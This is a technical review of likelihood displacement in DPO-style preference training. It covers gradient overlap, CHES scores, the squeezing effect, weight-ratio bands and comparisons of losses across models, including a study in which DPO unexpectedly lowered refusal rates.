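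⟨∇z_w, ∇z_l⟩ = −‖h‖²/M and ‖∇z_w‖² = ‖∇z_l‖² = ‖h‖²·(M − 1)/M.

With M candidates, the overlap is −1/(M − 1), which is −1 for two candidates and −0.1 for eleven. Because the overlap is negative, DPO raises the probability of the chosen token and lowers that of the rejected one.

The sign of the overlap depends on how evenly probability is spread across the tokens. If a third token has probability 0.9 and the chosen and rejected tokens have 0.05 each, both gradients point away from the third token, and the overlap is +0.42. The chosen token's log-probability still does not fall when h is fixed. Razin and colleagues prove that it changes in proportion to 1 − p_w + p_l, which is never negative, where p_w and p_l are the probabilities of the chosen and rejected tokens.

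Longer responses usually share some tokens. Suppose the two responses are identical except for one word in the middle. Before that word, the contexts are the same, so the shared tokens have identical gradients, which cancel in ∇z_w − ∇z_l. After it, DPO pushes the probability of each shared token up in the chosen response and down in the rejected one. Because the contexts differ only slightly, these two updates act on nearly the same parameters.

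When a token appears in both responses, the loss pushes its probability up in the chosen response and down in the rejected one, and the stronger push determines whether the probability rises or falls. A token's gradient is larger when the token is less predictable under the model. So if a shared token is less predictable after the rejected word than after the chosen word, the downward push is stronger and the token loses probability in both responses. Yuan and colleagues prove a version of this under the assumption, taken from the paper that introduced DPOP, that shared tokens are always more predictable after the chosen word.

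For example, if the chosen word has probability 0.9 and the rejected word 0.05, a step of size 1 raises the chosen word's log-probability by 1 − 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.15. (The theorem in the main text swaps the two probabilities, but the proof in the appendix has them in the correct order.) If the model gives each later token a probability of 0.9 after the chosen word and 0.8 after the rejected one, with a single alternative taking the rest, the log-probability of each later token in the chosen response falls by 0.02. Over eight such tokens the fall is 0.16, which exceeds the 0.15 gain and makes the chosen response less probable overall.

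If the shared tokens were more predictable after the rejected word, the same calculation would show their probabilities rising. Whether they rise or fall therefore depends on the model's predictions as well as the text of the pair. The proof is only a sketch of the mechanism, because it treats the gradient updates at matching positions as acting on the same logits while assuming that the probabilities at those positions differ.

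When the chosen and rejected responses begin with the same tokens, the update does not act directly on those tokens, but in a real network it can still lower their probabilities through the parameters they share with the differing word. Yuan and colleagues show in their appendix that this side effect can outweigh the gain on a differing last word, and that this is more likely when the shared beginning is long.

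### The response-format experiment

Yuan and colleagues tested these ideas on GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. For each tweet, labelled positive or negative, the correct label was the chosen response and the opposite label was the rejected one. They wrote the labels in four formats, fine-tuned the model, and then trained it with DPO.

| Format | Chosen response for a positive tweet | Gradient overlap | Chosen log-probability |
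| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single token | "Positive." | Soon negative | Rose |
| Short suffix | "Positive sentiment." | Positive | Fell |
| Long suffix | "Positive sentiment based on my judgement." | Positive and higher | Fell further |
| Prefix and suffix | "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement." | Measured only between tokens, for one example | Not reported |

For the last format, the gradient of every token in one chosen response was compared with that of every token in its rejected partner. The cosine between the gradients of "positive" and "negative" was below zero. The cosine was much higher between identical tokens, and close to 1 for some. This fits the explanation that shared tokens produce most of the overlap, and it is one motivation for losses that weight tokens differently.

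The paper also acknowledges that its equations predicted the wrong direction for the two suffix formats. The measured overlap in both was below the threshold at which DPO should lower the chosen response's probability, so the probability should have risen, but it fell. The overlap did rank all three formats correctly.

Interference between pairs may also be responsible, along with the looseness of the first-order approximation. The dataset contains only two distinct responses in each format, so the chosen response for every positive tweet is the rejected response for every negative one. Razin and colleagues show that, for single-token responses, this kind of contradiction makes the chosen response less likely whenever the two prompts' hidden representations have a positive inner product. They found a positive inner product in every case they checked in a dataset of short statements. But interference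 can't be the whole explanation, because the single-token format had the same contradiction and its chosen response became more likely.

### How the model can lower a single chosen token

Razin and colleagues found that training on single-token pairs can lower the probability of the chosen response, although the theory so far suggests that it should not. They trained models with DPO to answer "Yes" rather than "No" to a statement, using one prompt per run. The table shows the largest fall in the probability of "Yes" during training, averaged over up to ten prompts.

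| Model | With prior fine-tuning | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.96 | 0.84 |

The loss and the two tokens were the same in all six cases, but the drop in probability ranged from 0.15 to 0.96. Fine-tuning made the drop larger in OLMo and smaller in Gemma. Each figure is the largest drop between any two training steps. The probability may have risen before it fell, so a large drop does not necessarily count as likelihood displacement.

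The chosen token's probability can fall because real training also changes the hidden representation, h. Each token has its own vector in the last layer, called its unembedding, and the token's logit is the inner product of this vector with h. DPO moves h in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. If these are (1, 0) and (2, 1), the difference is (−1, −1), and moving h by that amount lowers the chosen logit by 1 and the rejected logit by 3. The margin widens by 2, but every token whose logit stays the same becomes more likely relative to both. The step also changes the unembeddings, which raises the chosen logit, so the net change in that logit depends on which effect is larger.

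Ren and Sutherland, who had studied models with fixed hidden representations, offered a competing explanation. They observed that pushing down a rejected token mostly moves its probability to tokens that are already likely, and suggested that this causes displacement. Razin and colleagues point out that the chosen token's probability cannot fall in that setting, because the push to raise it always compensates. An explanation of displacement therefore has to include changes in the hidden representation.

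### The CHES score

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of how similar a model's representations of the two responses are, the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. The model computes one hidden representation before each token of a response. If H_w is the sum of these vectors over the chosen response and H_l is the sum over the rejected one, then

CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖².

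If H_w is (2, 0) and H_l is (3, 1), their inner product is 6 and the squared length of H_w is 4, so the score is 6 − 4 = 2. If H_l is (0, 2) instead, the score is 0 − 4 = −4. The chosen response's probability should fall more when the score is higher.

The CHES formula resembles the one-step equation for DPO, in which the chosen response's probability falls when ⟨∇z_w, ∇z_l⟩ − ‖∇z_w‖² is positive. CHES uses two simplifications to replace the gradients with sums of hidden representations, which take much less compute.

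The first assumption is that the hidden representations are free parameters that training can adjust one by one. A real network computes them all from the same weights, so changing one changes others. Under the free-parameter assumption, the last layer's part of each gradient gives a sum of inner products between hidden representations, each multiplied by a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the tokens and the model's predictions.

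The second simplification sets every coefficient to 1. Across three models and two datasets, an average of just over 69 per cent of the coefficients were positive, so the simplification gets the sign wrong for a substantial minority. CHES also leaves out the effect of the unembeddings. As a result, it is always zero for single-token responses, because both sums then contain only the representation of the prompt. It therefore cannot explain why "Yes" fell so much further in Llama than in Gemma.

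The score doesn't include the loss's weights, because Razin and colleagues derived it for pure-margin losses. A natural way to include them is to multiply the second term by the weight ratio. The first example above then scores 6 − 4·(d_w/d_l), which is positive for DPO but negative for any ratio above 1.5. Their own extension to other losses agrees with this. They show that a chosen-likelihood term with coefficient λ adds λ·‖∇z_w‖² to the chosen log-probability's rate of change. This helps every pair, but whether it is enough to make the chosen log-probability rise depends on the pair.

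### Ranking pairs before training

Razin and colleagues then checked whether the score could identify the pairs responsible for displacement. They scored pairs from UltraFeedback, using one forward pass through the model and no training. They selected five subsets of 512 pairs: those with the lowest scores, those with the highest scores, and those around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on each subset with DPO and recorded the change in the mean log-probability of that subset's chosen responses. They did each training run three times, and used models from three families (OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B) and a second dataset, AlpacaFarm.

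In every model, ranking the UltraFeedback subsets by score gave the same order as ranking them by how far the chosen log-probability fell. Training on the highest-scoring pairs lowered the chosen log-probability severely, and training on the lowest-scoring pairs raised it.

Two other measures of similarity failed to predict displacement. One was edit distance, the number of token changes needed to turn one response into the other, adjusted for length. Earlier work had attributed displacement to pairs with a small edit distance. The other was the inner product of the two responses' final hidden representations. When Razin and colleagues selected subsets by either measure, the chosen log-probability rose in almost all of them, and the few falls were small.

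A small edit distance can cause displacement in a controlled test without being useful for finding the problem pairs in UltraFeedback. In the GPT-2 results, the responses differed by one word and the chosen one became less likely, but those pairs were artificial and consisted almost entirely of shared text. In an ordinary dataset, two responses can have few tokens in common and still have similar hidden representations.

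The rejected response was often longer than the chosen one in high-scoring pairs and often shorter in low-scoring pairs. Razin and colleagues attribute this to the inner products between current models' hidden representations, which are nearly always positive (over 99 per cent of them for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback). A longer rejected response therefore adds more positive terms to the score.

Response length can have a large effect on the score. If every hidden representation were the same unit vector, a chosen response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 200 would have a score of 100 × 200 − 100² = 10,000. Swapping the lengths would give −20,000. Real representations vary, but the example suggests an obvious alternative to CHES, the difference in length between the responses. The experiment did not include this as a baseline, so we can't tell how much of the score's success comes from length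 alone. In a later experiment on refusals, Razin and colleagues divided each sum by the response's length to avoid this bias.

Response length is also a plausible cause of displacement in its own right. A longer rejected response tends to have a larger gradient norm, which raises the weight ratio needed to protect the chosen response. In the extreme case above, if gradients behave like the hidden representations, the rejected gradient has twice the norm of the chosen one and the overlap is 1. The two responses then rise or fall together unless the weight ratio is exactly 2, which is also SimPO's ratio for this pair.

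With 512 pairs and batches of 32, each model received only 16 updates, so the results concern early training, when measurements made on the starting model should be most accurate. Razin and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the test with IPO on AlpacaFarm. We would expect this if the cause lies in the pairs, since DPO and IPO are both pure-margin losses.

### A class for the combination

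The percentile experiment used the same DPO formula and the same β on all five subsets, but the chosen log-probability rose on some and fell on others. Any classification based only on the loss gives the same prediction for all five, so it must be wrong about some of them. This applies to schemes based on gradient weights as well as to the surveys' categories.

The class that predicts displacement therefore depends on the loss, the data and the model together. For example, whether CPO's weight ratio is below, inside or above the disentanglement band depends on the training pairs and the model. A developer can still work out the class before training, but has to measure gradients or hidden representations, and repeat the measurements for a different model.

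Developers may already have their data and model and only need to choose a loss, and the losses do differ when the other two are fixed. Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on the summaries with nine losses. The chosen log-probability rose consistently under CPO, DPOP, RRHF and SLiC-HF, the four that explicitly protect the chosen response. It also rose under SPPO. The gradient overlap stayed in roughly the same range for all nine losses in both Mistral and Llama, which suggests that the choice of loss had little effect on it.

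The reply is right about the relative effects of losses. For the same pair and parameters, raising the chosen weight while keeping the rejected weight fixed always pushes the chosen log-probability further up. So a developer whose chosen log-probabilities are falling under DPO has good reason to try a loss with a higher ratio of chosen to rejected weight, even without measuring anything first.

The ranking doesn't determine whether any one loss raises or lowers the log-probabilities. Yuan and colleagues write that DPO tends to lower both on this dataset, which describes their Llama run well but not the Mistral run in which both rose. The comparison is also little help in predicting the effect of small changes to the weights. The four protective losses have ratios of 2 or more whenever their safeguards are active, and DPOP's reaches 501 with the settings in this experiment. At an overlap of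 0.85, the top of the band is only 1.38 times the bottom. A developer who wants the chosen response to rise and the rejected one to fall needs a ratio within that narrow band, and can't locate it from the loss formula.

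## When a falling chosen probability does harm

The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to 1, so when a chosen response loses probability, other responses gain it. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign for a training pair if the responses that gain are as good as the chosen one, for example because they mean the same thing. They call it catastrophic if the responses that gain are much worse, for example because they mean the opposite.

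Both definitions depend on responses outside the pair. A preference dataset contains no ratings of those responses, and neither z_w nor z_l shows which of them gained probability. Razin and colleagues therefore worked in two settings where good responses are easy to tell from bad ones.

### Training "No" over "Never"

The first setting was the single-token experiment from the last section, in which models learned to prefer "Yes" to "No". Razin and colleagues also tried pairs of tokens with similar meanings. The table covers the models with prior fine-tuning and also lists the tokens that gained probability.

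| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall in the chosen probability | Notable tokens that gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.69 (0.96 to 0.27) | Variants of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.84 (0.85 to 0.01) | "Yes", a variant of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.22 (0.99 to 0.77) | Variants of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.21 (0.65 to 0.44) | "yes", "Yeah", variants of "No" |
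| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 (0.99 to 0.03) | Variants of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.59 (0.98 to 0.39) | "Maybe", "No", "Never", variants of "Sure" |

The falls in chosen probability range from 0.21 to 0.96, and their size poorly predicts the harm. In the largest, the tokens that gained probability were the same word with a lowercase first letter or a leading space, so the fall was benign. The smallest was partly catastrophic because a model trained to answer "No" became more likely to answer "yes".

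Razin and colleagues explain this by noting that DPO moves the hidden representation in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. The log-probability of any other token then changes in proportion to the inner product of its unembedding with that difference, plus an amount that is the same for every token.

Suppose "No" is the chosen response and "Never" the rejected one, and that the first coordinate of an unembedding measures agreement and the second measures mildness. The vectors are (−2, 1) for "No", (−3, −1) for "Never" and (2, 1) for "Yes". The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, 2). Moving the hidden representation by that amount lowers the logit of "Never" by 5, leaves that of "No" unchanged and raises that of "Yes" by 4. "No" has gained on "Never", but "Yes" has gained the most, because moving away from "Never" also means moving towards "Yes".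 Real unembeddings have thousands of coordinates, which don't have such clear meanings, and training changes the unembeddings too. Still, Razin and colleagues often found that a large part of the difference was at right angles to the chosen token's unembedding. In this example, all of it is.

### Training on refusals

The second setting used whole answers to unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most such requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more often. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, and a separate judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. If the labels differed, the refusal became the chosen response. If both responses had the same label, a reward model picked the better one, although picking at random gave similar results.

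The DPO training was meant only to make the models refuse, but it made them refuse less often. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama, and it fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Since the training had no other aim, the drop was not a trade-off for greater helpfulness.

For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both responses were refusals. These pairs resemble "No" and "Never" because pushing down the rejected refusal also pushes down similar ones, including the chosen one, and harmful answers gain probability. But this can't be the whole explanation. When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs with two non-refusals, the chosen responses again lost probability and the refusal rate again dropped. The chosen responses in those pairs were themselves harmful answers, but lowering their probability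 didn't make the model safer, presumably because the probability went to other harmful answers.

Razin and colleagues compared two remedies. The first added a chosen-likelihood term to DPO, which increases the chosen weight and keeps all the pairs. The second kept the ordinary DPO loss but trained only on the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, which are the pairs whose two responses the model represents least similarly.

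Both remedies prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. It worked when filtering kept up to 15 per cent of the pairs, but refusals declined again when it kept more.

The main comparison does not include training on a random 5 per cent of the pairs. Training on less data could explain why refusals did not fall, but it would not easily explain why they rose. A better explanation is that pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tend to have low scores, so the filter mostly keeps pairs that teach the model to refuse. The chosen-likelihood term applies to every pair, so when neither response is a refusal, it directly rewards a harmful answer.

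Training on a different set of responses, drawn from a variety of models and labelled by people, also avoided the problem. With these pairs, DPO raised the chosen responses' probability and did not make the models less safe, even though both of its weights were the same as before.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give a more general account of where the lost probability goes. They prove that when training pushes down one token in a softmax, the most probable of the other tokens always gains probability. They call this the squeezing effect. It is strongest when the model's probabilities are concentrated on a few tokens and the token being pushed down is already unlikely.

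A downward push of size 1 on a token with probability p lowers its logit by 1 − p and raises every other token's logit by that other token's own probability, so the most probable of the other tokens gets the largest increase. In the example below, the rejected token starts with probability 0.001, and "others" refers to many very improbable tokens.

| Token | Before | After pushing the rejected token down | After also pushing the chosen token up |
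| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most probable | 0.900 | 0.956 | 0.829 |
| Chosen | 0.050 | 0.023 | 0.125 |
| Rejected | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.0003 |
| All others | 0.049 | 0.021 | 0.045 |

The downward push on the rejected token cuts the chosen token's probability by more than half. The rejected token already had almost no probability, so nearly all of the top token's gain came from the chosen token and the other tokens. *SPS* (2026) describes the same effect in reinforcement learning, where training also lowers the probability of some of the model's samples, and warns that this effect makes outputs less diverse.

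In the last column, the chosen token gains probability overall, so squeezing alone can't explain the single-token results. In longer responses, the upward push only partly compensates for squeezing. After the two responses diverge, the upward and downward pushes act in different contexts, so the top token in a rejected context can gain probability with no upward push there to counter it directly.

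Ren and Sutherland tested this on real models in their main experiment. They trained six small models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 pairs from each of two preference datasets. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, ChatGPT's rephrasings of both, answers to unrelated questions, and random sentences. None of these gained probability during DPO. The chosen responses' probability fell more slowly than that of their rephrasings, which the loss does not directly raise.

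They then looked for the missing probability in the model's top tokens. At each position in a chosen response, they took the token with the highest probability given the real text up to that point, and added up these tokens' log-probabilities. The total rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data, faster than the log-probability of the chosen responses had risen during supervised fine-tuning, from −130 to −90.

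The model predicts each of these top tokens from the chosen text before it, not from the previous top token, so together they do not form a response that the model would write. The rise shows that the model became much more certain of its top tokens, whether or not they were good. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this certainty reinforces the model's earlier biases and could explain why heavily trained models repeat phrases.

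To remedy this, they kept the loss the same but fine-tuned the model on both the chosen and rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones would no longer be so unlikely. Before DPO, this model won 47 per cent of comparisons with one fine-tuned on only the chosen responses. After four passes of DPO, it won 69 per cent with ChatGPT as the judge and 60 per cent with Claude. After six passes, the figures were 67 and 54 per cent. The top tokens' probability also grew more slowly. This is good evidence that squeezing does harm, although the estimate of how much depends on the judge.

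Mouiche and Bahi argue that lowering the probability of rejected responses is necessary for preference learning and becomes destructive only when a rejected response is already extremely improbable. Until then, the model can still learn from many rejected responses.

### Models that improve while the chosen response falls

Developers kept using DPO despite this because it often produced better models. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, were among the first to directly examine how the probability of chosen responses relates to model quality. They trained Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, and used a reward model to compare the outputs with those of other systems.

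The best results often came from models with mid-range likelihoods, rather than those with the highest chosen likelihood and the lowest rejected likelihood. Models with higher chosen likelihoods scored better on factual questions, while those with slightly lower ones produced more varied outputs and often had higher win rates. Adding a chosen-likelihood term barely affected performance when it hardly changed the likelihood. These are correlations, and many of the data points come from successive stages of the same runs, so likelihood varies with the amount of training.

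One explanation, from *Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025), is that following general instructions well involves many styles and several goals at once, so the improved model has to spread its probability over more responses than the reference model did. Chosen responses that began among the most probable therefore lose some of their probability. Factual questions have few good answers, so a model should instead concentrate its probability on those.

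To test this, Won and colleagues designed DPO-PG, which raises the chosen response's probability without raising the rejected one's. Chen and colleagues' disentanglement band is meant to produce the same outcome. Won and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on two instruction datasets and compared DPO-PG with ordinary DPO at four values of β.

| Dataset and benchmark | DPO, lowest to highest | DPO-PG |
| --- | --- | --- |
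| Magpie-Pro, Arena-Hard win rate | 18.5 to 23.4 | 19.6 |
| Magpie-Pro, Wild-Bench rating | 1141.7 to 1146.9 | 1130.1 |
| Magpie-G27, Arena-Hard win rate | 25.4 to 30.0 | 24.0 |
| Magpie-G27, Wild-Bench rating | 1136.9 to 1148.7 | 1130.1 |

On these open-ended tests, DPO-PG beat DPO only once, at the worst of the four settings. It did better than DPO across eight question-answering benchmarks, including tests of science, common sense and arithmetic. Won and colleagues report that result as an average ranking, which doesn't show how large the advantage was. They found similar trends with a Gemma model.

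This comparison is probably the strongest evidence against treating displacement as a failure in itself, because one method prevents displacement and the other allows it. It does not prove that the fall in probability caused the better answers, since DPO-PG also changes the rest of the update.

Shi and colleagues' measurements suggest that a single run can both spread probability, as this explanation says, and concentrate it, as the squeezing effect does. Under DPO and IPO, the entropy of the ten most probable tokens (a measure of how evenly they share probability) rose at first and later fell, and it often began to fall when the win rate stopped improving. The lost probability therefore goes to reasonable alternatives at first, but later the model gives too much of it to a few tokens. With the hinge loss, the entropy kept rising but the ten tokens' combined probability shrank, which made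 outputs more random and lowered their quality.

### A few tokens may account for much of the fall

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, looked at which tokens lose probability. After they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, most tokens' log-probabilities had changed by less than 2.5 in either direction, but the log-probability of the worst-affected token in each response had typically fallen by about 10. In a 200-token response, a single fall of 10 lowers the total log-probability as much as a fall of 0.05 in every token.

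They conclude that this is why generation improves while the chosen response becomes less likely. If the worst-affected token is an unusual choice of word, the model can write something equally good without it. If it is the final number in a calculation, the same fall in probability could make the answer wrong. So the distribution of the changes explains how displacement can be harmless, but it isn't enough to determine whether displacement is harmless in a given case.

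Im and colleagues attribute displacement to the DPO loss not controlling the pair's total probability. Their variant, N-DPO, divides log-probabilities by length and adds a penalty when the combined per-token probability of the two responses moves away from its starting value. When the total has fallen, the penalty raises the probability of both responses by adding to the chosen response's gradient weight and subtracting from the rejected one's.

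They say the least probable tokens dominate the penalty's gradient because each token's term contains the reciprocal of its probability. But that factor cancels, as it does for DPO.

The table compares N-DPO with DPO and with two losses that protect the chosen response. The chat score is the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The benchmark score is the average change, in percentage points, on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

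| Model and measure | Before training | DPO | DPO with chosen-likelihood term | DPOP | N-DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B, chat | 18.17 | 23.66 | 20.11 | 18.22 | 25.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 18.84 | 21.72 | 4.12 | 15.92 | 24.97 |
| OLMo-7B, chat | 4.50 | 8.96 | 2.69 | 4.42 | 9.88 |
| Mistral-7B, benchmarks | – | −2.80 | +3.88 | +0.81 | −0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, benchmarks | – | −3.25 | +0.53 | +1.38 | +3.04 |
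| OLMo-7B, benchmarks | – | −1.58 | −4.89 | +1.28 | +0.72 |

DPO raised the chat score of all three models and lowered all three benchmark averages. Without the length correction, though, Llama's win rate fell slightly, from 25.09 to 24.18. The two protective losses had lower chat scores than DPO in all six cases and better benchmark averages in five. This broadly agrees with Won and colleagues' results, although OLMo with the chosen-likelihood term did worse than DPO on both measures.

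Llama's chat score with that term is 4.12, far below where it started. This suggests that the benefit of preventing displacement also depends on how good the chosen responses are. If a model already writes better responses than the chosen ones in the dataset, making the chosen ones more probable makes the model worse.

N-DPO beat DPO on both measures for all three models. For Llama, its chat score was 15 per cent higher than DPO's, not more than 20 per cent as the paper's text states. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* reports that its own loss, SquaredPO, also reduced displacement and performed competitively with DPO on chat benchmarks. These results suggest that good chat performance doesn't require a large fall in the chosen response's probability, even if forcing that probability up often hurts.

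### Harm when the chosen response holds steady

The chosen probability can also stay level while a model gets worse. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026, not the Yuan of the margin-based analysis) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about company filings, using length-normalized DPO with a chosen-likelihood term. The chosen responses stayed close to their starting probability, and more than 96 per cent of the growth in the margin came from lowering the probability of the rejected ones.

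Yuan then tested three tasks with strict output formats, using eight training runs. Accuracy fell by 0.55 points when the model had to extract details from a filing, 3.52 points when it had to write a call to a software tool, and 30 points when it had to assign a question to one of five categories. The preference data contained no examples of the last task.

The correct answers to the test questions lost probability even though the chosen training responses did not. On the categorization task, their log-probability fell by 1.47 per token, which leaves each token with less than a quarter of its original probability on average. On the extraction task, it fell by 0.15. A developer who checked only the chosen training responses would have missed these drops. Every run included the chosen-likelihood term, so we can't tell how much of the damage that term caused or prevented.

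We can see why from the one-step equation. For any third response v, with log-probability z_v, the same argument as before gives

change in z_v ≈ η(d_w·⟨∇z_w, ∇z_v⟩ − d_l·⟨∇z_l, ∇z_v⟩).

The loss determines the two weights, but the two inner products depend on the model and on a third response outside the pair. This response could be a polite refusal or instructions for a crime. Suppose both of DPO's weights are 0.05 and the step size is 1. If the third response has an inner product of 0.4 with the chosen response and 0.1 with the rejected one, its log-probability rises by 0.015. If the inner products are swapped, its log-probability falls by 0.015. The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses change by the same amounts in both cases.

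A fall in the chosen log-probability is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that training has failed. The harm depends partly on the task. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO reduced performance in mathematics and reasoning, and notes that only a few responses to such questions are correct. Probability lost by the chosen response is then likely to go to wrong answers. A request for a short story has many good responses, so the same loss may do no harm.

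Whether a falling chosen probability does harm also depends on which responses gain probability, and the weights on the chosen and rejected responses do not identify them. To find out, a developer has to sample responses from the trained model and judge them, including on tasks that the preference data do not cover.

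## How well gradient classes predict training runs

Sorting losses by their gradient weights is useful only if the weights tell us something about real training runs. Three claims are easy to run together here:

- The weights predict whether the chosen and rejected log-probabilities will rise or fall.
- Changing the weights changes those directions.
- A model is better if its training held the chosen log-probability up and pushed the rejected one down.

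There is strong evidence that changing the weights changes the directions. The evidence that gradient classes predict training runs is mixed, and the evidence for better models is even weaker.

### Nine losses on the same summaries

Yuan and colleagues trained instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on TL;DR with nine losses. Each run made one pass through the data in batches of 16 pairs, at the same learning rate. They then compared the log-probabilities of held-out pairs with their predictions from each loss's weights. KTO was not one of the nine losses, and they made no prediction for it because its weight ratio depends on two settings that developers tune for each dataset.

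| Losses | Weight ratio | What the weights implied | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, R-DPO | 1 | Direction depends on the gradients | Both fell, except that DPO raised both in Mistral |
| CPO, DPOP, RRHF, SLiC-HF | Well above 1 when the safeguard is active | Chosen more likely to rise than under DPO | Chosen rose |
| SimPO, IPO (averaged over tokens) | n_l/n_w | If lengths are very unequal, chosen more likely to rise and rejected to fall | Both fell per token |
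| SPPO | Slightly above 1 | Chosen more likely to rise, rejected less likely to fall | Chosen rose, rejected fell |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the results closely match their analysis. That is too generous.

The prediction for the four losses that protect the chosen response was correct in both models, but it was easy to make because those losses include a term that rewards a higher chosen log-probability. A less obvious prediction, based on the weights, is that CPO should also raise the rejected log-probability. The gradient overlap in these runs was roughly 0.8 to 0.9, so if the two gradients have similar lengths, the top of the disentanglement band is no higher than 1.25. CPO's ratio never drops below 11 at these settings. The prediction is consistent with Yuan and colleagues' description of the two log-probabilities as moving together under all nine losses.

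For DPO and R-DPO, we can't make predictions from the weights without measuring the gradients. Yuan and colleagues' condition depends on both the overlap between the gradients and their lengths, but they plotted the overlap throughout these runs and not the lengths. We therefore can't check whether the condition would have predicted a rise in Mistral and a fall in Llama. In their GPT-2 experiment, where they compared the overlap with the lengths, the condition gave the wrong direction for two formats.

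The prediction seems to have failed for SimPO and IPO. Yuan and colleagues had argued that dividing by length favours the desired outcome when the chosen and rejected responses have very unequal lengths, though they don't report how unequal the lengths were in this dataset. When the average log-probabilities of both responses fell, they said this was expected because the loss depends only on the difference between the averages. That explanation would have fitted any run in which the difference grew. The averages also fell very far, with the plots for SimPO extending to about −40 per token. Even a token with a log-probability of −20 has a probability of only about two in a billion. There is little reason to expect gradients measured at the start of a run to describe it when the model changes this much.

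SPPO produced the outcome most developers want, and Yuan and colleagues count it as a success for the theory. But SPPO's ratio is above 1, which makes the rejected response less likely to fall. The ratio is only barely above 1, since they say that SPPO's constant 1/β is extremely large in practice. If it were 10,000 and both log-probabilities were −140, the ratio would be 1.03. With a ratio this close to 1, SPPO should behave almost exactly like DPO, which raised both log-probabilities in Mistral. The difference may come from how the two losses weight the pairs in the dataset. DPO gives less weight to pairs that the model has learned to rank, while SPPO's weights would hardly change for any pair.

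So the formula alone was enough to predict the direction only when the ratio was far from 1.

### Measuring the band during training

Chen and colleagues measured the gradients during training. They repeatedly recalculated the disentanglement band and plotted the loss's weight ratio against it, alongside the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. Their main dataset was UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 scored four responses to each prompt. They used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. They trained all the parameters of Pythia-410M, but only adapters for Pythia-2.8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

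| Model | Loss | Ratio compared with the band | Log-probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-410M | DPO, IPO | Repeatedly below | Both fell |
| Pythia-410M | CPO | Near the top or above | Both rose |
| Pythia-410M | SimPO | Mostly close to the band | Mixed |
| Pythia-2.8B | DPO, IPO, SimPO, TI-DPO | Often below | Both fell for long stretches |
| Pythia-2.8B | CPO | Near the top or above | Both rose |
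| Pythia-2.8B | DDRO | Outside | Desired pattern failed to appear |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DPO | Fluctuated around the band | Chosen drifted down |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DIL-BCE | Fairly stable | Little drift |

DPO's ratio is fixed at 1, so it falls below the band only when the band's lower edge rises above 1. This happens when the rejected gradient grows relative to the chosen one, or when the overlap rises.

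Chen and colleagues had found that disentangled losses usually avoid lowering the chosen response's likelihood along with the rejected one's. DDRO is a disentangled loss, but it left the band on Pythia-2.8B. Chen and colleagues conclude that the balance of the weights during training is a better predictor than the loss's family.

DDRO's weights may explain why. Its chosen weight never changes. Inside the band, the rejected response becomes less likely, so the rejected weight shrinks and the ratio rises. At the top edge, the rejected response's likelihood and the ratio both stop changing. If the gradients stayed fixed, DDRO's ratio would settle at that edge, where any shift in the band could leave it outside. DIL-BCE's ratio, by contrast, corrects itself at both edges. DIL-UKL has a constant chosen weight like DDRO's, and Chen and colleagues name these two losses when they report that ratios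 stay close to the edge of the band on Pythia-410M. A classification that considered how each weight changes, as well as whether the weights are tied together, might have flagged DDRO in advance, but nobody made that prediction before the run.

The agreement between band and curves shows that the one-step equations remain roughly accurate with AdamW and batches of 32 pairs, which was far from certain. It isn't a forecast, because the band at each step comes from the same gradients that determine the next change in the log-probabilities. If a developer has to train the model to find the band, the band can't tell them in advance how the curves will move.

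Chen and colleagues also judge the agreement by eye. They write that departures from the band "often coincide" with the undesired paths, but don't count the steps at which the band gave the correct signs. Without that count, we can't compare the band with a much cruder rule, such as "DPO lowers both and CPO raises both", which would get most of the table right. The band is more useful for SimPO, which behaved differently in the two Pythia models, and for DDRO.

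### Rebalancing the weights

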